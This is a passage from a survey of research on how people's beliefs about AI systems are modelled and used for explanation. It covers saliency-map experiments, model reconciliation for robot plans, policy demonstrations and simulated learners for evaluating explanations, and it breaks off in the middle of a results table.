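Kenny and colleagues used this idea in an online study in which 9 experts and 30 other people watched replays of the track tests. Before and after seeing the explanations, participants chose the reason for the car's behaviour closest to their own belief, predicted what the car would do under changed conditions, and said how confident they were. Afterwards, 8 of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 others chose better reasons than before. People whose choice of reason improved more also tended to improve more at prediction, which suggests that the two tasks measure related things.

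Since everybody answered the same questions twice, some of the change could come from thinking again about a puzzling scene. An earlier study by the same group, reported in a preprint with the same title (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024), helps to rule this out. One group of the 120 participants saw CW-Net's explanations and the other saw generic ones. Both groups then rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken first belief. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a large difference. However, a participant who reads the driver's belief may adopt it without having thought of it before.

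The researchers also collected scenes on public roads in Las Vegas and tested 100 people on them. They report that the explanations improved people's awareness of the situation when the car did something surprising and did not reduce it when the car behaved as expected. Saliency maps had less favourable results in the photograph experiments, possibly because, unlike CW-Net's concepts, they do not name what the network responded to.

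### What an average prior hides

Suppose two people are guessing whether a network's answer is "flagpole" or "barn". One gives "flagpole" a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Both then see a saliency map that they think is four times as likely if the answer is "flagpole" as if it is "barn". The first person's odds on "flagpole" go from 9:1 to 36:1, a posterior of 0.97. The second person's odds go from 1:9 to 4:9, a posterior of 0.31. The average of the two posteriors is 0.64.

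A researcher who first averages the priors gets 0.5, and updating it by the same likelihood ratio gives 0.80. That is far from the average of the two people's updated beliefs and does not match either person's belief.

The error also runs backwards. If the researcher knows only that the average rose from 0.50 to 0.64, the likelihood ratio that fits is 1.8. The natural conclusion would be that people make poor use of the map, although both of them followed Bayes' rule exactly. The more people disagree at the start, the weaker the same evidence looks:

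| The two priors | Average posterior | Likelihood ratio that fits the averages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.77 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.52 | 1.1 |

This matters for any model that researchers fit to group means, including the similarity-based theory of saliency maps. Its parameter $\lambda$ is the weight people give to a map. If the map's similarity to people's own maps is 0.4 higher for one label than for the other, a likelihood ratio of 4 corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 3.5. Fitting the model to the averages of the people with prior beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 would give about 1.4. An apparently weak response to maps may therefore partly reflect disagreement about which label the network will output.

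Two-choice predictions, which most of the photograph experiments used, can make a map's effect look smaller or larger than it is. If people always choose the label they think more probable, the pair at 0.9 and 0.1 splits evenly both before and after seeing the map, because the lower probability rises only to 0.31. The map then seems to have no effect. The pair at 0.7 and 0.3 goes from an even split to complete agreement, because the lower probability rises above one half, so the same map seems overwhelmingly persuasive.

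A group model can still help a developer predict how many users will misjudge a photograph, as long as the next users disagree among themselves as much as the last ones did. If they disagree more or less, the fitted $\lambda$ can give the wrong prediction. If a team of auditors all start at 0.5, for example, the model fitted to the divided pair predicts a posterior of 0.64, but they will reach 0.80.

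The obvious remedy is to measure each person's belief before and after the explanation. This requires more data from each person, and such data are often scarce, as they were in the CoAX study.

### How good people think an AI is

One way to stretch scarce data is to estimate individuals and the group together. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, did this with *item response theory*, a method that examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the test. They applied it to what people believe about somebody else's ability:

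$$x^o_{ij} = f(a^o_i - d^o_j)$$

Here $x^o_{ij}$ is the score that person *i* expects another agent to get on question set *j*, $a^o_i$ is the ability the person thinks that agent has, and $d^o_j$ is how hard the person thinks the set is for it. The function *f* converts the difference between ability and difficulty into a whole number of correct answers, with some random error. The researchers observe only the expected scores and estimate the other quantities from them.

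In the experiment, 203 online workers each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After every set, they estimated their own score and the score of either an AI system or another person. Two-thirds of them then saw the true scores. The rest never did, so that their estimates would reflect their prior expectations.

The researchers chose AI systems that were about as accurate on each topic as the people in the comparison. Without feedback, participants expected the AI to score 3.0 points higher than themselves, but another person to score only 0.8 points higher. Feedback only partly corrected this. After 16 sets, participants still rated an accurate AI about 0.6 points higher than an equally accurate person.

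People also formed separate views of the AI's ability in each topic. For the sets left out of the fitting, a model with four abilities typically assigned a probability of about 18% to a participant's actual estimate, compared with 16% for a model with a single ability and 8% for a random choice among the 13 possible scores. The extra abilities improved the predictions only slightly, perhaps partly because participants expected the AI's abilities to rise and fall together much more than a person's would, although the true correlations were similar.

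These results bear on whether people in the photograph experiments projected their own judgement onto the network or just thought it accurate. Kelly and colleagues found that participants' estimates of another person's performance tended to follow their estimates of their own, but their estimates of the AI's performance did so much less. A model that kept beliefs about the AI entirely separate from beliefs about oneself predicted later estimates slightly better than one that linked them. This favours the simpler explanation that people expect AI to perform well. The finding may not carry over to photographs, though, because people looking at a barn don't doubt their own answer as they would when stuck on a trivia question.

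### From one answer to the next

A person's estimate of an AI system's overall ability describes their beliefs only coarsely. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people generalise from a language model's answer to one question to how it will answer others. Each participant first estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The difference between the two estimates measures how much that one answer changed the participant's belief.

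The questions came from 79 tasks in two collections used to test language models. In a pilot survey with randomly chosen pairs, most answers changed nobody's estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a fairly small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used it to choose most of the later pairs. They collected 18,972 examples in all.

BERT also gave the best predictions on a final test of 492 pairs. Its AUC was 0.81, which means that, given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, it ranked them correctly 81% of the time. A baseline based only on whether the first answer was right had an AUC of 0.60, and GPT-4, with ten examples in its prompt, had 0.64. The test pairs came from the top and bottom 1% of the ranking the researchers used to select pairs, so they were probably easier to tell apart than ordinary ones.

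BERT predicted that people would revise their beliefs in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This fits a Bayesian account in which people expect the model to do well, so a wrong answer surprises them more.

The researchers then compared eight language models on how well people can judge where each will succeed. GPT-4 scored best when a user would rely on a model at 50% confidence, but worst when the user required 99%. The scores in the stricter test ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and were based on BERT's estimates of what people would believe, so they are weak evidence about any particular user.

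Vafa and colleagues had at least eight people judge each test pair and kept the majority response. If three of eight people changed their minds, the pair was recorded as having no effect. They acknowledge that they model people in the aggregate and that individuals may generalise differently. However, their model can make predictions about someone who has provided no data. The item response model has parameters for each participant, but it needs a series of estimates from that participant before those parameters are informative.

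### Following one person through a conversation

An explainer can gather data about what a person believes during their conversation. The partner model in *SNAPE* (Robrecht and Kopp, 2023) put the listener into fixed categories and ignored how uncertain those judgements were. Its successor, *SNAPE-PM*, uses probabilities and updates them by Bayesian inference.

The most recent version appears in *Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026). The system explains board games, so it tracks beliefs about the game, not about an AI. Besides what the listener knows, it estimates their expertise in the general field, cognitive load (how much of their working memory the task takes up), attentiveness and cooperativeness. According to the paper, an inattentive listener benefits from hearing the same thing again, while an attentive one who has not understood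 needs a rephrasing or a comparison.

Some invented numbers illustrate why the extra estimates are useful. Suppose the system has just explained a rule, and the listener doesn't respond:

| State of the listener | Probability before | Probability of silence in that state | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has understood | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Listened but did not understand | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
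| Was not listening | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The listener's most probable state is now inattention, so the system should repeat the rule. A partner model that tracked only knowledge would combine the last two rows and classify the listener as probably not having understood. The system might then rephrase an explanation that the listener had probably not heard.

In an online study, the researchers compared this system with one that did not adapt and one that adapted only to the listener's knowledge. They report that adapted explanations improved understanding and that the broader partner model had positive effects. This is some evidence that the estimates are useful, but it does not establish that they are correct, because repeating a rule can help somebody even if the estimate that prompted the repetition was wrong.

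Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025) used arguments instead of feedback in *Does Your AI Agent Get You?*. Their method, Persona, represents a person's beliefs as probabilities over *possible worlds*, each a complete account of which statements are true. All worlds start with the same probability. When somebody puts forward an argument, Persona estimates how probable the person considers it. It then divides that probability among the worlds where the argument holds and the remainder among the others, in proportion to each world's previous probability.

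Suppose there are eight equally probable worlds, and an argument holds in two of them. If the person considers the argument 67% probable, the probability of each of those two worlds rises from 0.125 to 0.335, and that of each of the other six falls to 0.055. Philosophers call this procedure Jeffrey conditioning. It takes the person's reaction to the argument as given and adjusts the rest of her beliefs to fit, whereas a model with a likelihood predicts how far the argument will change her beliefs.

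Persona also allows for people who use the confidence scale differently. It converts the stated confidence $\sigma$ into a probability *p* with two parameters for each person. For values of $\sigma$ above *s*, the formula is:

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma - s}{1 - s}\right)^{1/r}$$

The parameter *s* is the confidence the person states when she thinks the chances are even, and *r* sets how strongly her answers distort the probabilities. Three people might all rate an argument's credibility as "high", which the researchers coded as 0.7. If the first has *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 1, her underlying probability is 0.70. If the second has *s* = 0.5 and *r* = 3, hers is 0.87. If the third has *s* = 0.7, she says "high" when she thinks the chances are even, so her underlying probability is 0.50.

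To test the method, the researchers had people discuss with an AI assistant whether a fictional venue would suit a company event. In each of up to five rounds, participants rated their confidence in the assistant's argument, chose one of three counterarguments and ranked four overall views of the venue. Attention checks and coherence filters left 184 of the 200 participants. The researchers then looked for the values of *s* and *r* that made Persona's ranking of the four views closest to each participant's own.

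Persona reportedly outperformed earlier argumentation-based methods on these recorded dialogues. This result shows how well the method tracks people's views, but not whether it helps them, because the participants had already finished talking. The parameters should be interpreted cautiously, since four views have only 24 possible orders and quite different pairs of parameter values may fit a person equally well. The participants were also arguing about a venue, and someone with a clear opinion about a garden may have only a vague one about how a neural network works.

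### One answer, several causes

Statisticians call it an *identification problem* when different combinations of causes could produce the same behaviour and one can't tell from the data which combination did. For a researcher who knows only the posterior, Bayes' rule is one equation with two unknowns, the prior and the likelihood ratio. If somebody ends up 80% sure of "flagpole", she may have started at 50% and found the map fairly strong evidence (a likelihood ratio of 4), started at 20% and found it very strong (16), or started at 80% and found it uninformative (1).

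Inattention adds a third unknown. Suppose a person chooses "flagpole" in 60% of many similar trials. She may have paid full attention throughout, or she may choose it 70% of the time when she is attending but guess at random in half the trials (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.60). In the second case, her beliefs are stronger than in the first, and she needs a shorter experiment.

In the language-model study, too, inattention can be mistaken for a belief. A participant who leaves her estimate unchanged may think the two questions are unrelated, may have changed her mind too slightly to bother adjusting it, or may have clicked through without thinking. Attention checks help distinguish these cases, but filters that exclude incoherent answers may also remove people with unusual beliefs.

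In the barn example, three readers might all answer "barn" after being shown the map over the weathervane, but for different reasons. One reads the map correctly but is almost certain that the network is right. Another takes weathervanes as a sign of barns. The third never looked at the map. Asking for each reader's prior before showing the map removes one unknown, provided that the question does not change the belief. Further evidence can help distinguish the remaining possibilities if they predict different responses to it.

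A researcher could show the readers two maps, one over the weathervane and one over the barn door, and ask which they would expect if the network had answered "flagpole". The first reader should choose the weathervane and the second the barn door. The third, if she is still not looking, will choose at random, which the researcher should be able to detect by repeating the question with the maps in a different order. The question could raise the first reader's very low prior for "flagpole" by suggesting that the network might give that answer. It is therefore safer to ask it after she has made her prediction, or about another photograph, although her expectations about that photograph may be different.

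## How are a person's beliefs modelled when a plan or a robot's behaviour is explained?

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Whether it looks sensible to an observer depends on what they think each action requires, what it achieves, and how much time or other resources it uses. For example, somebody who doesn't know that a shelf has fallen and blocked the short route may suspect a malfunction when a delivery robot correctly takes the long one.

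*Model reconciliation*, which Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Kambhampati and colleagues introduced in 2017, explains a plan by correcting a person's mistaken beliefs about the robot's model of the task. The explainer uses two models: the one the robot plans with, and an explainee model, which describes what the person thinks the robot's model contains. The explainer tells the person about differences between the two until the robot's plan is also the best plan in the person's corrected model.

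### Stating the differences

A planning model lists the facts at the start, the goal, and the conditions, effects and cost of every action. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, define an explanation as a set of corrections $E$ that turns the person's model $M_H$ into an updated model $\widehat{M}_H$ in which

$$C(\pi^*, \widehat{M}_H) = C^*_{\widehat{M}_H}$$

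Here $\pi^*$ is the robot's plan, which is optimal in the robot's own model. The left-hand side is the cost of that plan in the person's updated model, and the right-hand side is the lowest cost of any plan in the same model. An explanation that meets this condition is *complete*, and a *minimally complete explanation* meets it with the fewest corrections.

Suppose a robot in a damaged building has to get from the entrance to a storeroom. Rubble has blocked the north corridor and made the south one slower, but the commander outside still has the old map:

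| Route | Cost in the robot's model | Cost in the commander's model | Commander's model after the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| North corridor | impassable | 4 | impassable |
| East corridor | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| South corridor | 12 | 9 | 9 |

The robot goes east at a cost of 6, but the commander expected it to go north at a cost of 4, so the plan seems wasteful to her. Once she hears that the north corridor is blocked, the lowest-cost route in her model also has a cost of 6, and the plan makes sense. That single statement is the minimally complete explanation. She is still wrong about the south corridor, but that does not affect how she judges the plan.

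A *model patch explanation* would state both differences. A *plan patch explanation* would state only the differences that concern actions in the plan. The two models agree about the east corridor, so the plan patch explanation would be empty here and the commander would still prefer the north.

To find a minimally complete explanation, a program starts from the person's model and tries corrections to it. After each one, it solves the planning problem again to check whether any plan is better than the one being explained. Ten differences can produce 1,024 combinations of corrections, so the search may be slow.

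The shortest explanation can also stop working when the person learns more. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. To someone who knows none of this, tucking the arm looks like a wasted step, and the shortest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If she later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, she will think the robot has left out a step. A *minimally monotonic explanation* is the shortest one that still works whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. For Fetch, it has two statements: moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers the torso.

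In this model, the commander accepts each statement completely and then works out the best route without error. The model has no degrees of belief, unlike the Bayesian models in earlier sections. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that people are not perfectly rational in this way.

### How people explain plans and judge them

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, tested the idea in two studies based on search and rescue. In the first, 22 students played the robot. Each saw 12 plans on an accurate map, beside a teammate's faulty map. They had to annotate the faulty map to convince the teammate that each plan would work and was the best available. Ten of them also had to use as little information as they thought necessary.

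The 12 students without this extra instruction mostly marked every difference, as in a model patch. Most of the explanations from the other ten were minimally complete. Sreedharan and colleagues take this as a sign that people often work out minimally complete explanations naturally.

That conclusion seems too strong, because those ten students were told to give explanations with the properties that define a minimally complete explanation. The study shows that people can find such an explanation when asked. Students who were free to say more did so, which the researchers suggest may be because the maps differed in only a few places and there was no time limit.

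The task also steered students towards stating differences between maps, so the comments they added on their own are better evidence of what people do unprompted. Some students compared the plan's cost with the cost of the alternatives. Others left out facts that the teammate could work out by watching the robot, such as that a corridor is clear if the robot drives through it. In a questionnaire, students were more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

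In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a robot's plan and a map that might be wrong, and had to say whether the plan was optimal or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one. They lost 5 points for an explanation, which appeared as corrections to the map, and no points for skipping a map.

People who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly made the right choice. But after a minimally complete explanation or a model patch, the right answer was always "optimal", so anyone who just trusted the robot would have done equally well. Plan patches provide a better test, because on five of the 12 maps they established only that the plan would work. The researchers report that people judged these plans correctly too, which suggests that people were checking the plan against the corrected map. The results don't show how much the explanations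 helped, because they cover only people who asked for one.

A robot can sometimes avoid having to explain itself by doing what the person expects. In this study, plans that were optimal on the commander's map had an average cost of 16 for the robot. The robot's own best plans had an average cost of 5.5 but needed an average of 2.5 statements to explain. Compromise plans had an average cost of 8.5 and needed one statement. These averages come from different sets of trials, so the comparison is approximate.

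Even when the plan was the best one on their own map, people asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The researchers attribute this to caution, which the scoring encouraged, and to the effort of checking a route. Asking was also sensible, because the instructions had warned that the map might be wrong and, for anyone who meant to answer, an explanation was worth its price if it raised the chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points (5 / 70).

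### When the person's model is unknown

In both studies, the researchers knew what the explainee believed about the building because they had supplied the map. Outside a laboratory, the explainer rarely knows what the explainee believes. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) reports that the original method assumed a known model of the person and that much later work relaxes this assumption.

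An explanation can be useless if it relies on a wrong model of the person's beliefs. If the commander already knows that the north corridor is blocked but thinks the south one costs only 5, telling her about the blockage will not change her mind. Watching what she does herself may not reveal the error, because the explainer needs to know what she thinks the robot's model contains. Sreedharan and colleagues point out that this can differ from the model she acts on. The two are the same only if she projects her own beliefs onto the robot.

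One solution is to work with **a set of possible models**. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the commander thinks the north corridor is clear. Independently, there is a 20% chance that she believes in a shortcut that would reduce the cost of the southern route to 5. The explainer can then calculate how likely each explanation is to succeed:

| Explanation | When it succeeds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
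| None | She knows about the north corridor and does not believe in the shortcut | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 |
| "The north corridor is blocked" | She does not believe in the shortcut | 0.80 |
| "The north corridor is blocked, and there is no southern shortcut" | Always | 1.00 |

Sreedharan and colleagues call this probability the explanation's *robustness*. A *conformant explanation* has a robustness of 1, so it works for every model in the set.

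Ten uncertain facts produce 1,024 possible models, but the program needs to check only two. The most permissive model includes every uncertain fact that would make the goal easier to reach, and the most restrictive includes every one that would make it harder. The robot's plan works in all the models if it works in the restrictive one, and if the permissive model allows no better plan, none of the others do either.

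The drawback is that the commander may have to listen to things she already knows. To avoid this, the explainer can first ask what she knows. In the book's example, the robot asks, "Are you aware that the path from P1 to P4 has collapsed?" If she says yes, no explanation is needed. But she learns of the collapse from the question itself, so an honest "no" describes only what she knew before she was asked.

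The paper also acknowledges that an explainer that keeps its explanations short by exploiting gaps in a person's knowledge could be accused of lying by omission. In the storeroom case, leaving the commander's mistake about the south corridor uncorrected is harmless unless she has to send someone else through it.

### Learning how explanations change people's reactions

Another solution is to learn **a stand-in for the person's model** from other people's reactions. Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, train a classifier to predict whether a person will find a step in the robot's behaviour understandable, given the messages the person has received. The explainer then looks for the set of messages $m$ that minimises

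$$C(m) + \alpha \sum_i \left(1 - \hat{L}(\text{step}_i, m)\right)$$

$C(m)$ is the cost of communicating the messages. $\hat{L}$ is 1 if the classifier predicts that the person will understand the step and 0 if not, so the sum counts the puzzling steps. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how much communication cost is acceptable to remove one puzzling step.

For example, suppose one message costs 1 and leaves two puzzling steps, while two messages cost 2 and leave none. With $\alpha$ = 0.4, the totals are 1.8 and 2, so the explainer sends one message. With $\alpha$ = 1, the totals are 3 and 2, so it sends two.

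The researchers first tested the classifier on simulated users and then on 45 online workers. The workers had read that a warehouse robot takes the shortest route and visits a certain station when its battery is low. They then watched a robot with a full battery take a detour to the station. They had not been told that it was carrying a fragile box and that fragile boxes need an inspection there. Over eight demonstrations, the workers received seven messages in random order and marked the steps they found inexplicable.

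A decision tree trained on these answers had an average cross-validation score of 0.935, but the researchers do not compare this with a simple baseline. Most steps on a route are ordinary moves, so a rule that called every step understandable might also have scored well.

The exact method would have produced two messages, that the box was fragile and that fragile boxes need inspection. According to the decision tree, the second message was enough, presumably because people could infer from it that the box was fragile. The formal definition of a minimally complete explanation does not allow for this kind of inference, although some students in the 2018 study relied on such inferences when they explained plans.

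The method assumes that new users will resemble earlier ones, and the study's design made this more likely. All the workers received the same instructions, and the researchers excluded seven who had found nothing inexplicable in the first demonstration. Those seven may have been inattentive, or may have understood the robot differently. The researchers propose sorting users into groups and learning a separate classifier for each. They did not test whether the messages their method would choose improve anyone's understanding.

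The classifier also predicts only whether a message will satisfy people, and a false message might satisfy them just as well. Chakraborti and colleagues warn in their 2020 survey that explanations of this kind may no longer be true. The original method avoids this problem because every correction must agree with the robot's model.

### Assuming a simpler model

Without data about users, the explainer can assume that the person has **a simplified version of the robot's model**, with some kinds of fact missing. For instance, a commander who has never thought about rubble has a model in which every corridor is passable. Removing facts in this way never makes a workable plan impossible, so the robot's plan still works in her model, and the explainer only has to deal with the alternatives she prefers.

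Suppose a person asks why the robot did not go north. The explainer looks for the smallest set of facts missing from her model that would rule out the northern route, and adds them to it. Even if her model is empty, so that she thinks any plan would work, the method can still produce an answer, though it may include more than she needs.

Supplying missing information works less well when a person has false beliefs rather than gaps in their knowledge. For example, telling a commander about rubble will still rule out the northern route, but it won't reassure them if they wrongly think the east corridor has collapsed. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest letting people ask separately about any step they believe is impossible.

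A simplified model can also help someone who has all the facts but cannot work through them. The original method cannot help her, because there is no difference to state. Simplifying the problem leaves her with fewer facts to consider when she compares the plans.

### An assistive robot that infers beliefs from questions

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheelchair-mounted robot arm for people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks why the robot cannot do something, a language model infers from the question what the user must believe, without a full model of the person. For example, "Why can't you grasp the greenish cup?" implies that the user believes there is a cup within view and that the robot can grasp cups.

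The program compares these assumptions with the robot's records in a fixed order. It checks whether the object is in the robot's database, whether the action is available, whether the robot has detected the object in the scene, and whether a condition for the action is missing, then reports the mismatch it finds. The user can also correct the robot, for example by telling it that the microwave is open, and the program updates the robot's records.

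The experimenters tested the system without users. They operated the real robot in two demonstrations, then ran 40 simulated episodes three times each. An author and a language model judged whether the answers matched a reference. The system scored 100% when the robot had not detected an object and 79% when a condition for the action was missing.

Many of the errors in the second group came from unusual names in the robot's records. The records listed a kitchen cabinet by the name of an IKEA product, and the language model sometimes took it for a bag. Adding a dictionary of such names raised the score to 92%. These scores show that the program can usually find the relevant fact, but Besch and colleagues leave a user study of whether hearing it helps people to future work.

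Starting from a user's question limits what the explainer has to know, because the user has already pointed to the problem. But the user has to notice the problem first. The driver who wrongly believed that the self-driving car had detected the cyclist, for instance, had no reason to ask.

### Explaining by demonstration

A robot's behaviour can itself serve as an explanation if it reveals the robot's objectives. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) used simulated driving to teach people about a self-driving car's priorities in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*. The car chose its path using a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from other cars and how sharply it accelerated. A car that gives little weight to distance will cut in front of another vehicle to change lanes, while a cautious one will brake and merge behind it. Both drive the same way on an empty road, so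 people can't learn there how much weight each gives to distance.

Inferring an objective from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Here the person does the inferring. As in Bayesian Teaching, the program chooses the traffic situations most likely to lead the modelled learner to the true weights.

The choice therefore depends on how the learner reasons. An *exact* learner rules out any set of weights for which the observed path is not the best. An *approximate* learner also accepts weights whose best path is similar to the observed one. One version keeps every set of weights whose best path is within a distance $\tau$ of the observed path. Another makes the likelihood proportional to $e^{-\lambda d}$, where $d$ is the distance between the two paths.

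In the following invented example, the learner sees one demonstration and starts with equal probabilities for three driving styles:

| Driving style | Distance between its best path and the observed one | Exact learner | Approximate, $\tau$ = 1 m | Approximate, $\lambda$ = 1 per metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive (the true style) | 0 m | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Moderate | 0.5 m | 0 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
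| Cautious | 4 m | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The exact learner is now certain, so it needs no more demonstrations. Both approximate learners still need an example that distinguishes the aggressive style from the moderate one. In the actual study, the program that assumed an exact learner showed people only one demonstration.

Huang and colleagues compared this program with five that assumed different approximate learners. They recruited 191 people and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. After the demonstrations, participants saw six new traffic situations and predicted which of four paths the car would take. Each participant's score combined accuracy with confidence, so a confident mistake lowered it more than a hesitant one.

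The program that measured the physical distance between paths and used a fixed cut-off did best, and significantly better than the program that assumed an exact learner (p = 0.025). But the researchers chose it as the best of five after seeing the results, and a standard correction for five comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.13. Most of the other approximate models did little better than the exact one. The study therefore gives some support to one approximate model, but not to approximate models in general.

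To test whether choosing demonstrations was worthwhile, the researchers also showed 28 other people eight random traffic situations. The best program's average score was higher than this group's, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.23). The program that assumed an exact learner appeared to do worse than random selection, so assuming too capable a learner may be worse than having no model of the learner.

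People who had seen the car merge in front of another vehicle, but never behind one, tended to expect it always to merge in front. They did worse on the missing case than people who had seen neither. The researchers had not built this pattern into any of their learner models. When they added examples so that the demonstrations covered every type of manoeuvre, their best program did better than random selection (p = 0.049), but random examples with the same coverage did not (p = 0.159). This is weak evidence that both the learner model and the coverage helped.

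### Inferring goals or copying actions

Someone who expects a car always to merge in front may just expect it to do what it did last time, without inferring its priorities. A person could likewise learn any *policy*, a rule that determines what a system does in each situation, either by inferring the system's goals or by expecting it to repeat its past behaviour. Methods that model how a person learns a policy from examples typically assume that the person infers goals. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) makes this assumption and proposes a fully Bayesian way to choose the examples.

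*Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) compared this assumption with *imitation*, in which the learner predicts the action the system took in similar situations. CoAX, which models people as predicting from remembered cases, makes an assumption similar to imitation.

Suppose a demonstration shows a cleaning robot turning left at a junction where its charger is on the left. A person must then predict what it will do at a similar-looking junction where the charger is on the right. Someone who has inferred that the robot is heading for its charger expects it to turn right, while someone who imitates the demonstrated action expects it to turn left again. A few well-chosen examples may be enough for someone who infers the goal, but someone who imitates needs examples that resemble every kind of situation they will have to predict.

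The researchers first simulated both learners in three settings: a grid with rewards and penalties, a small version of the game Pac-Man, and the choice of drugs for a simulated HIV patient. For each setting, they selected one set of examples to suit the goal-inferring learner and another to suit the imitator. They then gave both sets to both learners.

Learners usually predicted the policy much better from examples selected for their own way of learning. In the two exceptions, examples selected for the other way worked about as well on at least one measure, but not better. With suitable examples, learners that imitated predicted more actions correctly in Pac-Man and the HIV task, while learners that inferred goals did so on the grid, where imitators lacked important spatial information.

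Lage and colleagues then showed 147 people examples from either the grid or the HIV task and asked them to predict the system's actions in new situations. The researchers expected goal inference to be harder in the HIV task because each drug's effects are less obvious. They report that participants used different strategies in different contexts, and that examples selected for the right strategy improved predictions in some cases.

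The researchers had deliberately chosen examples and test situations in which the two simulated learners would perform differently, so the experiment shows that a wrong assumption about the learner can matter, but not how often it would with ordinary examples. A developer who does not know which strategy people will use could first show them a few examples like the two junctions, where goal inference and imitation lead to different predictions, and use their answers to choose the remaining demonstrations.

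## How can a simulated learner be used to evaluate explanations?

Lage and colleagues tried their examples on simulated learners before showing them to people. Other researchers use simulated learners to evaluate explanations in general. They give explanations to one learner but not another, set both the same task and compare the scores. If a learner predicts a network's output correctly 80% of the time with saliency maps and 70% without them, the maps raise that learner's accuracy by 10 percentage points.

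An ideal learner uses all the evidence, so its gain from an explanation measures the information available in that explanation. The gain of a model of a person should measure how much of that information people extract, which may be much less. Suppose a saliency map has one bright pixel in the corner whenever the network is wrong. An ideal learner that had seen enough of these maps would predict every error, but most people would never notice the pixel.

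Many simulated learners are ordinary machine-learning models, which learn from a limited number of examples and don't learn as people do. If such a model succeeds at a task, the explanation and any other data the model received must together contain enough information for that task. If it fails, the information may still be present in a form the model could not learn to use.

### Student models

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) treat an explanation as a message from a teacher to a student. The teacher, the target system, was a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The students were other models that learned to reproduce its answers. During training, some students also saw which words an attribution method had ranked in the top 10% for importance. In the test, all students saw only the reviews.

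Withholding the explanations during the test prevents them from giving away the answers. For example, an explainer could highlight the first few words of every positive review and the next few words of every negative one. A student that saw these highlights during the test could tell the answer from their position without having learned anything about the teacher. The researchers tried this code, and it didn't help their students.

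The students learned from the highlights in one of two ways. *Attention regularisation* penalises a student for giving weight to words that the explanation did not highlight. In *multitask learning*, the student has to predict the highlighted words as well as the teacher's answer. The table shows how often one student model, BERT-base, matched the teacher:

| Source of the highlights | Attention regularisation, 2,000 reviews | Multitask learning, 8,000 reviews |
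|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 92.6% | 94.9% |
| Trivial code | 88.3% | 93.8% |
| Random words | 92.4% | 94.5% |
| LIME | 92.6% | 95.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6% | 95.2% |
| The teacher's attention weights | 95.2% | 96.6% |

Attention weights, which control how the teacher combines information from different words, did best here. They also helped a student without an attention mechanism, so the result was not just due to the student and teacher having similar designs.

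But the rankings depended on the student. The researchers compared rankings from different combinations of student and learning method using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.52 and the lowest was 0.28. Changing the settings of a single type of student made little difference (τ = 0.95).

The researchers also tested 30 people on 60 reviews, with highlights on only the first 40. People matched the teacher on 68% of the last 20 after training with LIME, 69% with attention weights and 75% with random words. None of the differences was statistically significant. The student models in the table gained less than 3 percentage points from the best highlights, so a study with about ten people per group had little chance of detecting a similar effect. Its results neither confirm nor refute the ranking from the student models.

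### Agents that take the participant's place

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) designed their learners to imitate the conditions of a user study more closely. In their method, SimEvals, researchers generate cases that contain what a participant would see and the right answer. They train a model, the *agent*, to give that answer, then measure its accuracy on new cases. They repeat this for each type of explanation and use the results to decide which types to test on people.

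Unlike Pruthi's students, the agent still has the explanation during the test, as participants in most user studies do. The researchers applied the method to three tasks:

- **Forward simulation:** predict whether a model will classify somebody's income as high or low.
- **Counterfactual reasoning:** say whether a model's output would rise if one feature increased. Participants saw this as a question about whether a longer piece of furniture would cost more.
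- **Finding a data bug:** say whether a model's training data contained a particular error, in which the average age had replaced the real ages of some high earners.

Besides LIME, the researchers tested three types of explanation. SHAP divides the system's output among the features. Anchors gives a rule that is usually enough to determine the output. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so the contributions serve as the explanation.

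| Task | Explanation | Agent's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
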